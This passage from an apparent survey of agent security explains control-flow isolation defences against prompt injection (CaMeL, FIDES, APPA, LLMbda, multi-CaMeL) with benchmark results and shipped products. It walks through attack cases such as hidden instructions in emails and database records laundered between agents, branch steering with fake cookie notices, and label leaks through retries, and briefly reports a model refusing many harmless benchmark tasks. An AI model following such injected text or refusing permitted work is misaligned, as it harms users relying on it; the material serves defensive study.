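To summarize the emails for the user with variables alone, the planner would have to read the variable that holds them, and its next choice of tool would again depend on what strangers wrote. A **planner with a quarantined model** can have that model write the summary, receive only the name of a second variable that holds it, and send the contents without reading them, so the emails don't affect its choice of tools. A hostile email could still make the summary false or empty.

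Some tasks require the planner to use information from the emails. For example, the user may want a calendar event only if one of the emails contains a meeting request. FIDES can have the quarantined model check for a request and return yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

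The table shows how much of the emails' content the planner has read when it chooses the final tool call.

| Task | Basic planner | Variables only | Variables and a quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the three emails | Full text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Send a summary of them | Full text | Full text | Nothing |
| Create an event if one asks for a meeting | Full text | Full text | A yes or no |

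Strictly speaking, the last cell breaks the rule, because the yes or no comes from untrusted text. FIDES handles this by ranking types of data by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a fixed list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text. An attacker could cause or prevent the calendar event but couldn't use that answer to give the planner new instructions. The exception is reasonable for a calendar event but would be a poor fit for deciding whether to pay someone.

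### FIDES in a developer's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has included FIDES as an experimental feature since May 2026. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables by default. Developers can turn this off and rely on the policy checks alone, which makes the agent easier to debug and avoids the cost of a second model.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains the policy checks with the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. A public report contains hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and publish it. With hiding turned off, the main model reads the instructions and may follow them. It can open the file because the policies allow reading. The file's private label then applies to the whole context, so the framework blocks the public comment or asks the user to approve it.

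In this setting, the attacker changes the control flow, since the agent opens a file its task didn't require. The policy prevents only the harmful call that would follow. That is enough only if the developer has marked every harmful tool correctly.

The framework treats data from unlabelled sources as trusted and public, so labelling mistakes could easily happen. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be untrusted instead. That would be safer when someone forgets a label, but it would probably block more legitimate work. Another limitation is that a context stays untrusted for the rest of a run unless the developer explicitly removes the content that made it untrusted.

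### What control-flow integrity guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues formally define the property that CaMeL's fixed program provides. A **control-flow plan** is a program, specified in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order. The program may use tool results and intermediate computations to determine this. An agent has **control-flow integrity** if its execution stays within such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

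This can be written in two lines. Let $u$ be the user's instruction, $e$ the other trusted information and $r$ the results that the tools return. Then

$$P = \mathrm{plan}(u, e)$$

$$\tau = P(r)$$

where $P$ is the program and $\tau$ is the sequence of tools the agent actually calls. An attacker may control part of $r$ but has no influence on $P$. The set of possible sequences is therefore fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text.

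Untrusted data can select among the planned branches but can't add new ones. Suppose the program pays invoices below €500 and asks a manager about the rest. Someone can choose the branch that pays without asking by sending an invoice for €499, but they can't make the agent delete the mailbox, because no branch does that.

The value of the guarantee depends on how narrow the plan is. A program that lets the quarantined model choose freely among all the agent's tools satisfies the definition but offers little protection. A plan can also be wrong because the planner misunderstood the user. The definition counts tool descriptions as trusted, so the guarantee doesn't cover a malicious description from a plugin registry, which Kolluri and colleagues also exclude from their threat model.

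The definition doesn't cover tool-call arguments, so Peters-Gill and colleagues add a second condition. They call a system "CaMeL-secure" if it has control-flow integrity and also enforces a given security policy on every tool call. If the policy is empty, the two properties are the same. They also show that a group of agents can lack control-flow integrity even if each agent has it.

FIDES fits the definition less closely because it does not start with a complete program. As long as all untrusted text stays in variables, the planner's choices are just as independent of that text. Once the planner inspects free text, however, an attacker may influence which tools it tries to call, and protection then comes from the policies that block consequential calls.

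According to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, FIDES's developers have proved a guarantee about information flow, but only for one fixed type of agent loop. CaMeL can run whatever program the planner writes, but it has no comparable theorem. The paper describes gaps in CaMeL's tracking through which private information can escape, though these gaps don't let an attacker add tool calls to the program.

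The LLMbda paper also criticises the exception for yes-or-no answers in FIDES, because someone reviewing a run can't tell whether such an answer was harmless or leaked something. LLMbda makes every exception an explicit step in the program. Its guarantee covers any program written in its language, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proofs.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

Many agents don't need a system as general as CaMeL or FIDES. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs, all meant to stop untrusted input that an agent has read from triggering a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current types of language model, so every design restricts what the agent can do.

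| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker may still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results; any action not on the list | Content shown to the user by an action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any data | Changing the plan in response to what it finds | Content passed to planned calls |
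| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools processes each document, and only checked results are combined | Free-form results and comparisons between documents | The result for the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted content only as variables | Planning based on what the content says | Values inside the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Steps that the planner didn't foresee | Values inside the program, and which planned branch runs |
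| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose, for example after turning it into a database query | Details of the request that the later answer might need | The step that uses the prompt |

Unlike the rest, context minimisation addresses hostile text in the user's own message. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer tries to manipulate a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote.

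For example, a user might ask an agent that uses the map-reduce pattern to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate isolated model reads each file and returns only yes or no. An attacker could get a malicious file wrongly included in the email, but could do the same by uploading a fake invoice. The malicious file can't make the agent open other files or change the recipient.

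Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, they consider plan-then-execute, the dual model and code-then-execute. Plan-then-execute, the simplest of these, is enough for a request such as sending today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two calls and a fixed recipient, so text in a calendar entry can alter the body of the email but can't redirect it. For a software engineering agent, their overview lists only the dual model.

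### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent must complete ordinary tasks while some of the data contains attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines every user task with every attacker goal from the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Combinations |
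|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to transfer as much money as possible to another account. Code then checks the state of the simulated environment to determine whether the user or the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

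AgentDojo's three main measures are the share of tasks the agent completes without attacks, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. As with memory defences, a low attack success rate means little without the other two.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code on all the original cases. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, which was the lowest attack success rate in the comparison. Without attacks, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (29.9%), while the competing SecureClaw system completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed its task in 31.0% of cases. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and CaMeL's own developers might have achieved better results.

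The policies account for part of the drop in completed tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks. LLMbda, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

*SPA*, a 2026 design that also fixes the plan before reading any data, separates the effects of the plan and the checks more clearly. With the plan alone, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.0% of tasks. Adding information-flow checks on the arguments stopped the remaining four attacks but reduced task success further, to 29.0%. Isolating the control flow therefore provided nearly all the security in this test, though a benchmark with more data-flow attacks would probably show a greater benefit from the checks.

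The original GPT-4o tests of FIDES show that hiding text in variables isn't enough if the planner can choose to inspect it. Attacks succeeded in 152 cases against a basic agent, in 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and in none with the checks on. Without attacks, the undefended basic agent completed about 82% of all tasks, while FIDES with checks completed about 52%. About a fifth of the tasks require the planner to choose actions based on what it finds, and many of those are in banking and Slack, where FIDES fell furthest behind the basic agent.

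Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to FIDES. Agents in real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions, so an undefended agent that acts freely isn't a realistic alternative. They therefore repeated the test with reasoning models and counted how many approvals each agent would need. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
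|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, FIDES completes about twice as many tasks on its own as the basic agent and needs less than half as many approvals. Attacks could not succeed in this setup, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any harmful call. Real users who tire of approval requests may be less careful, though fewer requests should help.

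Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner the policies and the label of its context. The planner can therefore avoid inspecting a variable when doing so would block a later step. It can also ask the user to endorse content instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. But the planner then treats the whole email as trusted, including any hidden instruction that the user overlooked.

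Isolation doesn't always reduce task success. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites. No attack succeeded with any of the four models, and Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every setting. With o3-mini on the simulated Reddit, Prudentia completed 58.3% of tasks and the basic agent completed 25.0%. The injected instructions often confused the basic agent. These tasks suit the design particularly well, because the agent never has to read a post to decide what to do next.

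## What does control-flow isolation leave open, and what does it cost?

Many tasks, unlike those on WASP's simulated websites, depend on what the agent reads, and isolated agents usually complete fewer of them. Hostile text can also do damage without changing the plan, and a system of several agents may not be isolated even if each agent is.

### Damage inside an intact plan

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), when the plan is fixed, hostile text can influence a run only through the values the plan uses. These values can become arguments of tool calls, decide which planned branch runs, or reach the user as an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model copies notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. The notes leak even though every step was part of the plan.

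CaMeL defends against corrupted arguments mainly through its policies. Garby and colleagues measured how much protection these add, using AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of these, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the attacker could also use the planned calls. With the model MiMo-v2.5, 3 of 141 attacks in this second group succeeded when the policies were off, and none succeeded when they were on.

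With the policies off, two attacks also succeeded in the first group, where a fixed plan should have been enough to stop them. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and selected among them based on the file's contents. The attacks could succeed without departing from the fixed plan because it allowed almost anything.

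Policies also work poorly when the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. Suppose the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies, and an attacker has replaced the file's contents. This case is outside CaMeL's threat model. A policy could block every payment based on a file, but it would block legitimate ones too.

Overall attack success rates can hide these problems. *SPIDES* (2026), which tests defences for browser agents, uses 50 scenarios with injected instructions and only six with false data. A defence that stopped all 50 but missed three of the six would have an overall attack success rate of about 5%. One of the systems compared had an attack success rate of 43.3% to 63.3% on the false-data scenarios, depending on the model.

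### Rankings, reviews and other judgements

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to rank ten suppliers, and one supplier has filled its website with praise for itself. If the praise moves that supplier to the top, the agent has followed its plan and passed every policy check, but the user gets a bad recommendation.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgement integrity and define it as

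$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $d$ is the material the agent has to assess, and $J$ is the agent's decision. The attacker adds $\delta$, which is irrelevant because it wouldn't change a correct reasoner's answer. For example, adding self-praise to a research paper shouldn't change the score a reviewing agent gives it.

According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL fully protects the agent's instructions and data flow but not its judgements. Isolation can't easily be extended to judgements, because the agent has to weigh the untrusted text as evidence. Filters and special training may reduce the text's influence on those judgements, but they don't guarantee protection.

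Qu and colleagues consider the objection that the property is too vague to be useful. They reply that naming it at least exposes a gap in existing defences. The definition works well for self-praise but is harder to apply to a plausible false claim about delivery times, because a careful reasoner with no other source might believe the claim too.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

If a user asks the email assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list in Ana's message, the planner can't choose the tools until something has read the list. A program can include branches for tasks the planner anticipates, but the list might include others. Letting the planner read the message would solve this, but it would also let a hostile message influence the plan.

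This is the main reason CaMeL agents fail at harmless tasks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues. Often an agent can't tell that it needs another step until a tool returns its result, and by then the program is final. In other runs, one agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates the user had specified, so it returned data for something similar. The agent that had requested the data used it because its program didn't check whether the data matched the request.

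FIDES can let the planner read the message, but the agent then loses access to consequential tools. Reading more data can't restore that access, because combining labels never makes them less restrictive. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that lets the agent keep its tools.

APPA moves the risky reading into a temporary branch:

1. The main agent opens the branch and fixes the form of the answer, such as a ticket number within a given range and a severity level from a list. Free text isn't allowed.
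2. The branch receives a copy of the conversation and its current label, so any secrets in the conversation stay protected.
3. The branch reads the web page or email. Only the branch's label becomes more restrictive.
4. Ordinary software checks that the answer has the agreed form and discards the rest of the branch's text.
5. The main agent receives the answer and continues with its tools.

The form limits what a hostile page can pass back, but the answer could still be false. For example, a page could cause the branch to report a low severity for a serious fault. The organisation deploying the agent has to decide whether to treat such answers as trusted, and the main agent keeps all its tools only if they are. Discarding the branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

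When APPA refuses a call, it also suggests how the agent could proceed. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that exact call, or use a branch. These suggestions mattered even more than branching in a test with GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office workflows. The agent completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the suggestions.

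Across three models, APPA completed 87% to 91% of Bench-Corp tasks, and no attack succeeded. Versions with relaxed enforcement completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. On AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks based on OWASP's agentic list, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% and again stopped every attack.

These results are encouraging, but the 1,320 runs with APPA repeat only 44 task designs. Kravchenko and colleagues built Bench-Corp themselves, and their corresponding author works at the vendor Archestra. They also configured the FIDES agents used for comparison. Those agents completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. But the agents had no policies for several of the benchmark's rules, such as the order of approvals, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES itself.

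### Secure agents in an insecure system

In many multi-agent systems, each agent treats the orchestrator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL. They built one with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

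1. The database agent fetched the records into a variable. Its planner never saw them.
2. The orchestrator stored the records in a variable of its own and had a quarantined model summarise them.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner read the hidden instruction and wrote a program with an additional email to the outside address.

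The first two agents kept their control-flow integrity, since they ran the same programs with and without the attack. The system as a whole lost it, because untrusted text became a trusted instruction when it passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

A proof also shows that the problem is general. If users can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool or agent, then every system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool has some user request for which outside data shapes an agent's plan. The proof doesn't show that such requests are common. Protecting agents individually is still worthwhile. In all five trials, it stopped an attack that depended on the database agent opening a private database.

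The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of variables, whose contents the planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the variables keep their provenance. The orchestrator would therefore tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to Julie, and would pass the summary separately as a variable.

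This rule restores the system's control-flow integrity. In principle, each call to another agent can be replaced by that agent's program, producing one large plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the protocol on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Each attack success rate below is a percentage of 949 attempts, and each completion rate is a percentage of 97 harmless tasks.

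| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
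| Average attack success | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | | | |

The constructed attack works even though the average attack success rate with individual protection is only 0.2%. That average corresponds to about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of them boundary laundering. Such an attack succeeds only if the orchestrator copies the hostile text into an instruction, the receiving agent has the tool the attacker needs, and its planner follows the instruction. The constructed example meets all three conditions, but most of the benchmark's fixed attacks probably don't. The 0.2% therefore measures how often those fixed attacks happened to reach the gap, and an attacker who aimed at it might succeed much more often.

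The average of 12.9% without protection comes almost entirely from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than real immunity.

Stronger models lose less, but the loss can still be substantial. Under multi-CaMeL, task completion rates fell by about 50 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 for GPT-5.5 and 17 for Fable 5. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

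On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Fable 5 lost more than GPT-5.5, the reverse of the result on the other benchmark. Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.9%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. The paper calls the loss "modest for the strongest models", but each of these two models lost about 20 points on one of the benchmarks. Most of the loss comes from CaMeL itself, and the new protocol adds a smaller amount.

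All these tests ran without security policies, so multi-CaMeL's zero does not measure its resistance to attacks that change only the data. The proof covers only systems in which each agent takes requests from a single other agent. Extending it to agents that talk as equals or share a memory would need further work.

### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent looks at a screen and then clicks or types, so it normally needs to see the result of each action before choosing the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, by Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), tests whether a planner that never sees the screen can control such an agent.

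The planner writes the whole program in advance, including fallbacks for many possible screens. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model checks whether the description meets a condition, such as a cookie notice being visible. The interpreter uses the yes-or-no answer to choose a branch. When a step requires a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

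Programs of this kind are long, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of a typical program consists of fallbacks that never run.

The fixed plan stops hostile text on the screen from adding actions, but an attacker can still mislead the vision model so that execution follows a planned branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this **branch steering**. In one test, an advert imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advert and ended up on the attacker's site. Another attack altered an advert's pixels so that the vision model returned the wrong position for a button.

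CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but the same click can log in, delete a file or open an advert, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but neither check was reliable. Broader checks caught more attacks but blocked more harmless actions.

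These attacks get harder as the attacker's goal becomes more specific. Almost every browsing task includes a step for cookie notices, but to redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would probably have to deceive the vision model several times in a row. The user can also inspect a written plan before the agent starts.

The table shows the share of tasks completed on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. A task counts as completed if any attempt succeeded.

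| Vision model and tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS, 60 tasks | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA, 76 tasks | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| UI-TARS, all 339 automatically scored tasks | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

Each of the first three sets has as many tasks as the model solved without isolation, so the figures appear to show how much of its earlier performance each model kept. The paper's claim that isolation retains "up to 57%" of a frontier model's performance refers to the Claude row with five attempts, and the figure with one attempt is 28%. Five attempts help in practice only if someone can tell which one worked and the failed ones did no harm. The unprotected Claude agent was limited to 15 steps and scored well below its published result with 50, so the loss relative to the 50-step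 agent is probably larger.

The paper also reports a 19% improvement for a small model, based on scores of 29.0% for the isolated agent and 24.4% for the unprotected one. However, the isolated agent had three attempts. With one attempt, it would score about 22%, slightly below the unprotected agent. Both reported scores seem to include 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successful by default.

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. GPT-5 completed 12 of 17 tasks, the most of the nine planners tested. Better planners may therefore reduce the performance loss from isolation, but they won't prevent branch steering, because the deception never reaches the planner.

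### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Even policies that are easy to write depend on software that tracks data correctly. In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Garby and colleagues found two ways for private information to escape CaMeL's tracking.

The first leak can occur when a program skips a step. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a secret account balance is above some amount. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens but otherwise leaves it labelled public, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the balance.

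The second leak occurs when a policy blocks a program, because the block can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret. CaMeL lets the planner try again, but the code that manages retries is outside the part that tracks data, so repeated blocks can leak the whole secret one fact at a time.

FIDES's proof covers only one agent loop and leaves out secrets that affect which steps run, while CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues therefore designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. Conversations with the model are part of the language, so a program can create a quarantined model by opening a separate conversation.

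The main theorem compares two runs whose inputs look the same to an observer but may differ in data the observer isn't allowed to see. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ give the probability of each visible outcome in the two runs. Then some $\omega$ exists with

$$\mu_0 \le \omega, \qquad \mu_1 \le \omega, \qquad \sum_x \omega(x) \le 1$$

where the first two inequalities hold for every outcome $x$. If both programs always finish, the probabilities in $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ each add up to 1. There is then no room for $\omega$ to be larger than either, so $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ must be equal and the observer learns nothing. If a program sometimes fails to finish, the observer may learn something from that.

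The same theorem also protects trusted results from untrusted data, a stricter guarantee than control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that it rules out branch steering that changes the agent's visible actions, whereas CaMeL and multi-CaMeL allow such steering.

A useful agent sometimes has to act on untrusted data. LLMbda's `endorse` command allows this by relabelling an untrusted value as trusted. Endorsing a value can still lead to a bad action, though a second theorem shows that it can't expose secrets. The guarantee depends on developers labelling every source correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

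Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The table shows the number of completed runs, out of 48, when there were no attacks.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, checks on, no endorsement | not tested | 26 |
| CaMeL, checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, checks on | 18 | 18 |

Randori did much better than CaMeL with checks on, but it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which could explain part of the difference. The test also had only 16 different tasks, so the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way. Both successful attacks on Randori used the case in which the user tells the agent to pay as a file instructs, where the planner had endorsed the file's contents in advance.

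Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL inherits the first leak, since it uses CaMeL's interpreter. It avoids the second because it doesn't retry failed programs. Garby and colleagues also noticed that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into text. This could matter more for multi-CaMeL, because an orchestrator typically writes instructions by inserting values into text, and the protocol relies on the interpreter to detect untrusted ones. No attack succeeded in the multi-CaMeL tests, but the reply to the critique doesn't address this point.

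### When memory reaches the planner

An agent with long-term memory may break the assumption that its plan depends only on trusted information. In the design that Xu and colleagues studied, the planner receives retrieved memories together with the request. For session $s$, the plan is then

$$P_s = \mathrm{plan}(u_s, e, m_s)$$

where $u_s$ is the request, $e$ is the trusted information and $m_s$ is what the agent retrieves from memory. If $m_s$ includes a note based on last month's email from a stranger, that stranger can influence which tools the plan contains. The interpreter would still follow the plan exactly, and the quarantine in the current session would make no difference.

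This is boundary laundering between sessions instead of between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues come close to describing this problem when they warn against reusing an agent's conversation history in later calls, because the history may contain untrusted results. Qu and colleagues argue that labels on sensitive data must persist across sessions. Neither paper tests a CaMeL agent with long-term memory.

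The designs already described suggest two ways to keep the guarantee. The software could give the planner only memories that come from the user or another trusted source, or it could also pass the other memories as variables that the planner can't read. Both require a reliable record of where each memory came from, and both would prevent the planner from adapting its plan to useful information from a supplier's earlier email.

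The APPA tests give a rough idea of the trade-off between security and task completion. In AgentThreatBench's memory tasks, the simpler FIDES configuration left the route from memory to the user unchecked. It completed all 150 runs under ordinary instructions, but 103 of 150 attacks succeeded when the instructions encouraged the agent to follow embedded commands. APPA stopped all the attacks but completed only 71 of the 150 ordinary runs.

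### Isolation in shipped products

Microsoft has gone furthest in offering these designs to developers, but its versions are still experimental. In its Agent Framework, the quarantined model has no tools and can answer only one question at a time. Microsoft describes the approval requests as coarse because users can approve or reject a blocked call but don't see the full reasoning behind the labels.

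Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second, opt-in experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. GitHub's tool server can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. The agent combines these labels as it works and checks them before certain calls. These checks would stop a known attack in which a public bug report leads the agent to publish private code.

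The experiment covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. To add another server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, developers have to describe each tool's output, write a function that assigns its labels, and choose or write a policy. Qu and colleagues consider this kind of work impractical for agents with large collections of third-party tools.

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version of control-flow isolation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model pattern. The critic is a separate model that approves or rejects each action the planner proposes. It receives only a description of the action, never the raw web page, so text on the page can't reach it directly.

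Chrome's planner reads web pages, which Parker says makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. Chrome therefore doesn't have control-flow integrity. An injected action can enter the plan, and Chrome relies on the critic and other checks to stop it. Google Cloud says the critic vetoes hijacked actions, while Parker more cautiously calls it an extra layer of defence. The critic might still approve a planned purchase of the wrong product.

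Chrome also limits which websites the agent may use for a task and asks the user before payments and other sensitive steps. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type, but the first version tracks only the second group. Neither Google nor Microsoft gives attack success rates for these products in the posts that describe them.

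## How do developers use a taxonomy when they build an agent?

Neither memory hardening nor control-flow isolation prevents every failure, and both can make an agent slower or less useful. A team therefore has to work out which failures its agent could have and which justify a control. Microsoft recommends using its taxonomy for this during design, alongside ordinary threat modelling, in which a team works through how a system could go wrong or be attacked. Security staff can also use the taxonomy to plan test attacks before launch, and risk managers can use it as an overview.

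### From categories to design decisions

For each category, the team asks whether the failure can occur in its agent, under what conditions, and which control would prevent or detect it. An email assistant that never creates other agents, for example, isn't exposed to agent provisioning poisoning. The team should still record the reason, so that if someone later lets the assistant hand work to helper agents, developers can see that the answer has changed.

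In the test by Bryan and colleagues, memory poisoning depended on three conditions: the assistant chose what to save, nothing checked its notes, and it relied on them when it answered mail. Their two proposed remedies address the first two conditions. The third is harder to remove because the memory has little use unless the assistant relies on it.

Clarity, one of two open-source tools announced in Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), supports this kind of discussion before a team writes any code. It prompts the team with questions about the problem, possible solutions and what might fail. In Microsoft's example, a team wants to add real-time collaboration to a document editor. Clarity prompts the team to consider whether users need to see one another's cursors or only to avoid losing work, because the two answers can lead to different architectures with different failure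 modes.

For the failure analysis, several AI "thinkers" separately examine the design from angles such as security, human factors and operations. The team then groups related failures, traces their causes and plans how to manage them. Models can miss the same failures, so a published taxonomy is still a useful second source. Microsoft doesn't link its own taxonomy to Clarity in the announcement, so the team may have to introduce the taxonomy's categories.

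Clarity saves the results as text files next to the code and tracks how they depend on each other. When the problem statement changes, it prompts the team to revisit the failure analysis. That would help with the provisioning example, provided someone updates the problem statement when adding the helper agents.

Microsoft says the most expensive safety failures it sees "almost always" come from design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an agent a tool without working through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, developers have largely built the system. Microsoft is describing its own experience and gives no figures, but the claim fits the defences described earlier. Adding a filter to a finished email assistant is fairly easy, whereas separating its planner from the mail it reads means rebuilding much of the assistant.

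### Microsoft's lifecycle for AI

In February 2026, Microsoft extended its Security Development Lifecycle to cover AI. It argues that traditional threat models don't account for attacks such as prompt injection, and that models and tools change too fast for the usual reviews to keep up. The extension covers six areas. The last column of the table lists failure modes that each area could address, but Microsoft doesn't make this link.

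| Area | Microsoft's description, in short | Related failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling for AI | Finding threats and mitigations specific to AI workflows | Potentially all |
| Observability | Making risks visible early | Insufficient transparency and accountability; session context contamination |
| Memory protections | Safeguarding sensitive data in AI contexts | Memory theft; memory poisoning |
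| Agent identity and role-based access | Securing systems with several agents | Agent impersonation; incorrect permissions |
| Model publishing | Processes for releasing and managing models | Agent compromise through a malicious model |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Stopping a system safely when something goes wrong | Excessive agency; resource exhaustion |

The description of memory protections suggests they are mainly meant to prevent leaks, but Microsoft warns elsewhere in the announcement that attackers could poison cached memory to skew results or trigger malicious commands. Control-flow isolation isn't one of the six areas, although Microsoft's toolkit for building agents includes an experimental version of it.

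The announcement gives each area only a line and promises practical guidance "in the coming months". Several later publications address some of these areas. Clarity and the test tool RAMPART came out in May 2026. Microsoft had already used both internally, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. The five principles for agent memory followed in June. None of this shows how consistently the company's product teams apply the new guidance, or what happens when an agent fails a review.

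### What a year of red teaming found

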